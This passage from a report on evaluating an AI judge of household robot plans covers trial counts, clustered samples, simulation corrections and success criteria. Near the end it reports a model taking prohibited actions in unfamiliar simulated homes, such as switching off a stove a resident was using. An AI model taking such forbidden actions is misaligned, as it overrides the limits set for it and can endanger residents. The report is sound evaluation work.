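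People's answers may change as they get used to the robot. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) studies care providers who teach a robot over several visits, using a statistical model that accounts for repeated measurements from the same person and for the number of visits. It also compares participants' estimates of the robot's performance with its score on a fixed list of criteria. Asking residents for similar estimates, with and without telling them the verdict, would show whether "approved" makes them too confident. They should give these estimates only after answering the questions about preferences.

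For each failure, two people who don't know the verdict should identify the first of the four premises that was false: the map of the scene, the skills, the reading of the goal or the assumptions about preferences. The order matters because one error can cause another. If the map puts the carton 5 cm too far to the left, the robot may miss it, and the failure will look like a bad grasp.

### How many runs the study needs

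Twenty successes in 20 trials look convincing, but they leave a lot of doubt. The lowest true success rate compatible with a perfect record, using an exact 95% interval, is

lower limit = 0.025^(1/*n*)

where *n* is the number of trials. For 20 trials this is about 83%, so the robot could still fail one task in six.

To estimate a success rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, the researchers need about

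*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

independent runs. For a rate near 90% and a margin of five points, that is about 138 runs. For a rate near 80% it is about 246, because results vary more when failures are more common.

Most robot studies are much smaller, typically with 20 to 40 trials, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Results from so few trials can be misleading. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a policy, a network that controls the arm directly, on grasping an object shaped like the letter E. The policy succeeded in 65% of 300 physical runs, but in three separate sets of 20 runs it succeeded in 55%, 75% and 75%.

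Repeated runs of a few tasks count for less than their number suggests. If the planner misunderstands "prep the vegetables", it will probably misunderstand it again with another random seed. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent runs that a clustered sample is worth:

effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of runs per task, and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task. If *ρ* is 0.3, 140 runs spread over 5 tasks give as much information as about 15 independent runs, while 140 runs spread over 70 tasks give as much as about 108. If *ρ* is 1, repeating a task adds no information. In *GuideFetch*, two sources of plans gave the controller identical instructions and therefore identical outcomes, so its researchers counted each pair once.

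Runs in the same home are also related, because they share a fridge, a floor plan and residents. With four approved plans per home and a correlation of 0.1, the study would need about 180 runs in 45 homes to be as precise as 138 independent runs. Another 60 runs of rejected plans, spread evenly over the same homes, would be enough to estimate the share of good plans among them to within about 11 percentage points, if that share is near 25%. At half an hour per run, including the time to reset the room, the 240 runs would take 120 hours of robot time, which is expensive but feasible for a well-funded laboratory.

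Researchers could save time by choosing the most informative trials instead of drawing them at random. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this with at most 100 physical trials, varying factors such as table height and object position. The household study would have to adjust its results for this selection, since deliberately difficult kitchens would make the robot seem worse than it is.

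### Correcting simulated results with physical runs

Researchers can simulate thousands of plans for the cost of a few physical runs, but the simulator may be too optimistic. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of physical runs to measure this error and remove it from the simulated average:

estimate = average simulated result for many plans + average of (real result − simulated result) for the paired plans

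The paired plans are a random subset that the researchers test both in simulation and on the robot. Suppose they simulate 1,000 approved plans and 84% succeed. They also test 100 other approved plans from the same pool both ways.

| | Succeeds in simulation | Fails in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on the robot | 68 | 2 |
| Fails on the robot | 12 | 18 |

In this group, 80% of plans succeed in simulation and 70% on the robot, so the correction is −10 points. This lowers the estimate from 84% to 74%. The 95% margin is about 7.4 points, compared with 9.0 for the 100 physical runs alone. Without the simulator, the researchers would have needed about 146 physical runs to get the same margin.

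The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor, but the method saves work only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results themselves. When real and simulated results are equally variable, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them.

The judge's verdict can't replace the simulator's result here, because every approved plan has the same verdict. The predicted success rate would be 100%, the correction would be the failure rate in the physical runs, and the estimate would equal the success rate in those runs. PerceptTwin's simulator has the same problem, because the judge can approve only plans that run in it without a blocked step. To improve the estimate, the researchers would need predictions that differ between approved plans, such as results from a simulator that models slipping grasps or a judge's estimate of each plan's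 probability of success.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method with a Franka arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photo and used 60 paired evaluations at a time. In the best case, the method saved just over 25% of the physical evaluations.

The close agreement between the three corrected estimates in *Beyond Binary Success* was probably luck. Correction with 1,000 simulated runs changed the estimates from 55%, 75% and 75% to 66%, 70% and 71%. But the simulated and real outcomes disagreed in 19 of the 60 paired runs, so corrected estimates from sets of 20 independent runs should typically vary by about 12 points, slightly more than uncorrected ones.

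### How closely simulated and real success agree

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) found a strong correlation between simulated and real success across most of the policies it tested, and the Gaussian-splatting study from 2025 reports correlations of at least 0.897. These figures compare the average success rates of different policies, so they show whether a simulator can rank policies but not whether it can predict which run will fail. If every policy did 30 percentage points worse on the robot than in simulation, the correlation would be perfect even though every simulated success rate was far too high.

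Prediction-powered inference needs agreement on individual cases, which is harder to achieve. Badithela and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 for a policy whose scores they averaged over five starting positions per object. For a second policy, scored one starting position at a time, the correlation was 0.59, and the method reduced the number of physical evaluations needed by just over 20%. When they left out the starting position on which this policy did worst, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method no longer reduced the number needed.

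A simulator may easily distinguish hard cases from easy ones but fail to predict small differences among the easy ones. A good judge removes many of the plans that would obviously fail, so the approved plans may be too similar for the simulator to help. The researchers should run a pilot with approved plans to measure the correlation between simulated and physical results before they rely on simulation to reduce the number of physical runs.

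These correlations also come from robots that pick up, push or place objects. None of them concerns whole household plans, or whether residents accept the result.

### Results for and against the judge

The researchers should decide in advance what would count as success. The clearest evidence that the judge works would be a large gap between the success rates of approved and rejected plans. If 75% of approved plans passed all three tests on the robot, compared with 25% of the rejected plans it ran, the judge would clearly be separating good plans from bad ones. If the rates were 75% and 70%, the judge's approval would barely help predict whether a plan succeeds.

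The gap in success rate between approved and rejected plans should also appear within each type of chore. A judge that approved most tidying plans and rejected most cooking plans could produce a large overall gap just because cooking is harder. The judge should also do better than a simple precondition checker, which needs much less computation.

A low success rate for approved plans wouldn't necessarily mean the judge was wrong to approve them, because even correct plans fail when the robot's skills are unreliable. The recorded causes of failure would help distinguish bad approvals from unreliable skills. If grasps often slipped, the robot would need a better gripper. There would be evidence against the judge if many plans finished with the wrong result, if precision were much lower for plans approved after feedback than for those approved the first time, or if residents often objected to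 plans the judge had called acceptable.

Some findings would apply only to the robot and homes in the study. A different arm would change the skills and their preconditions, and a new planner would change the share of good plans that reach the judge. Results can also depend on the home. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested Gemma, an open-weight language model, on household assistance tasks in a simulated main house and ten others. In the other ten, Gemma succeeded in 42.0% of 174 combinations of home and task. If it had done as well as it did on the same tasks in the main house, it would have succeeded in 60.3%. A scripted program had completed all 174, so none was impossible.

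In the new homes, Gemma also took prohibited actions in 15 episodes, compared with none in the main run. In seven of the eight homes that included a cooking task, it switched off the stove while a resident was using it. A judge tested only in the main house could have a perfect safety record without ever encountering this mistake.

Even a study of 45 homes would give only an average. An average success rate of 90% could mean that the robot does about equally well in every home, or that it succeeds 95% of the time in 40 homes and 50% of the time in the other five. With only four approved plans per home, Ana and Ben could not tell which kind of home they live in.
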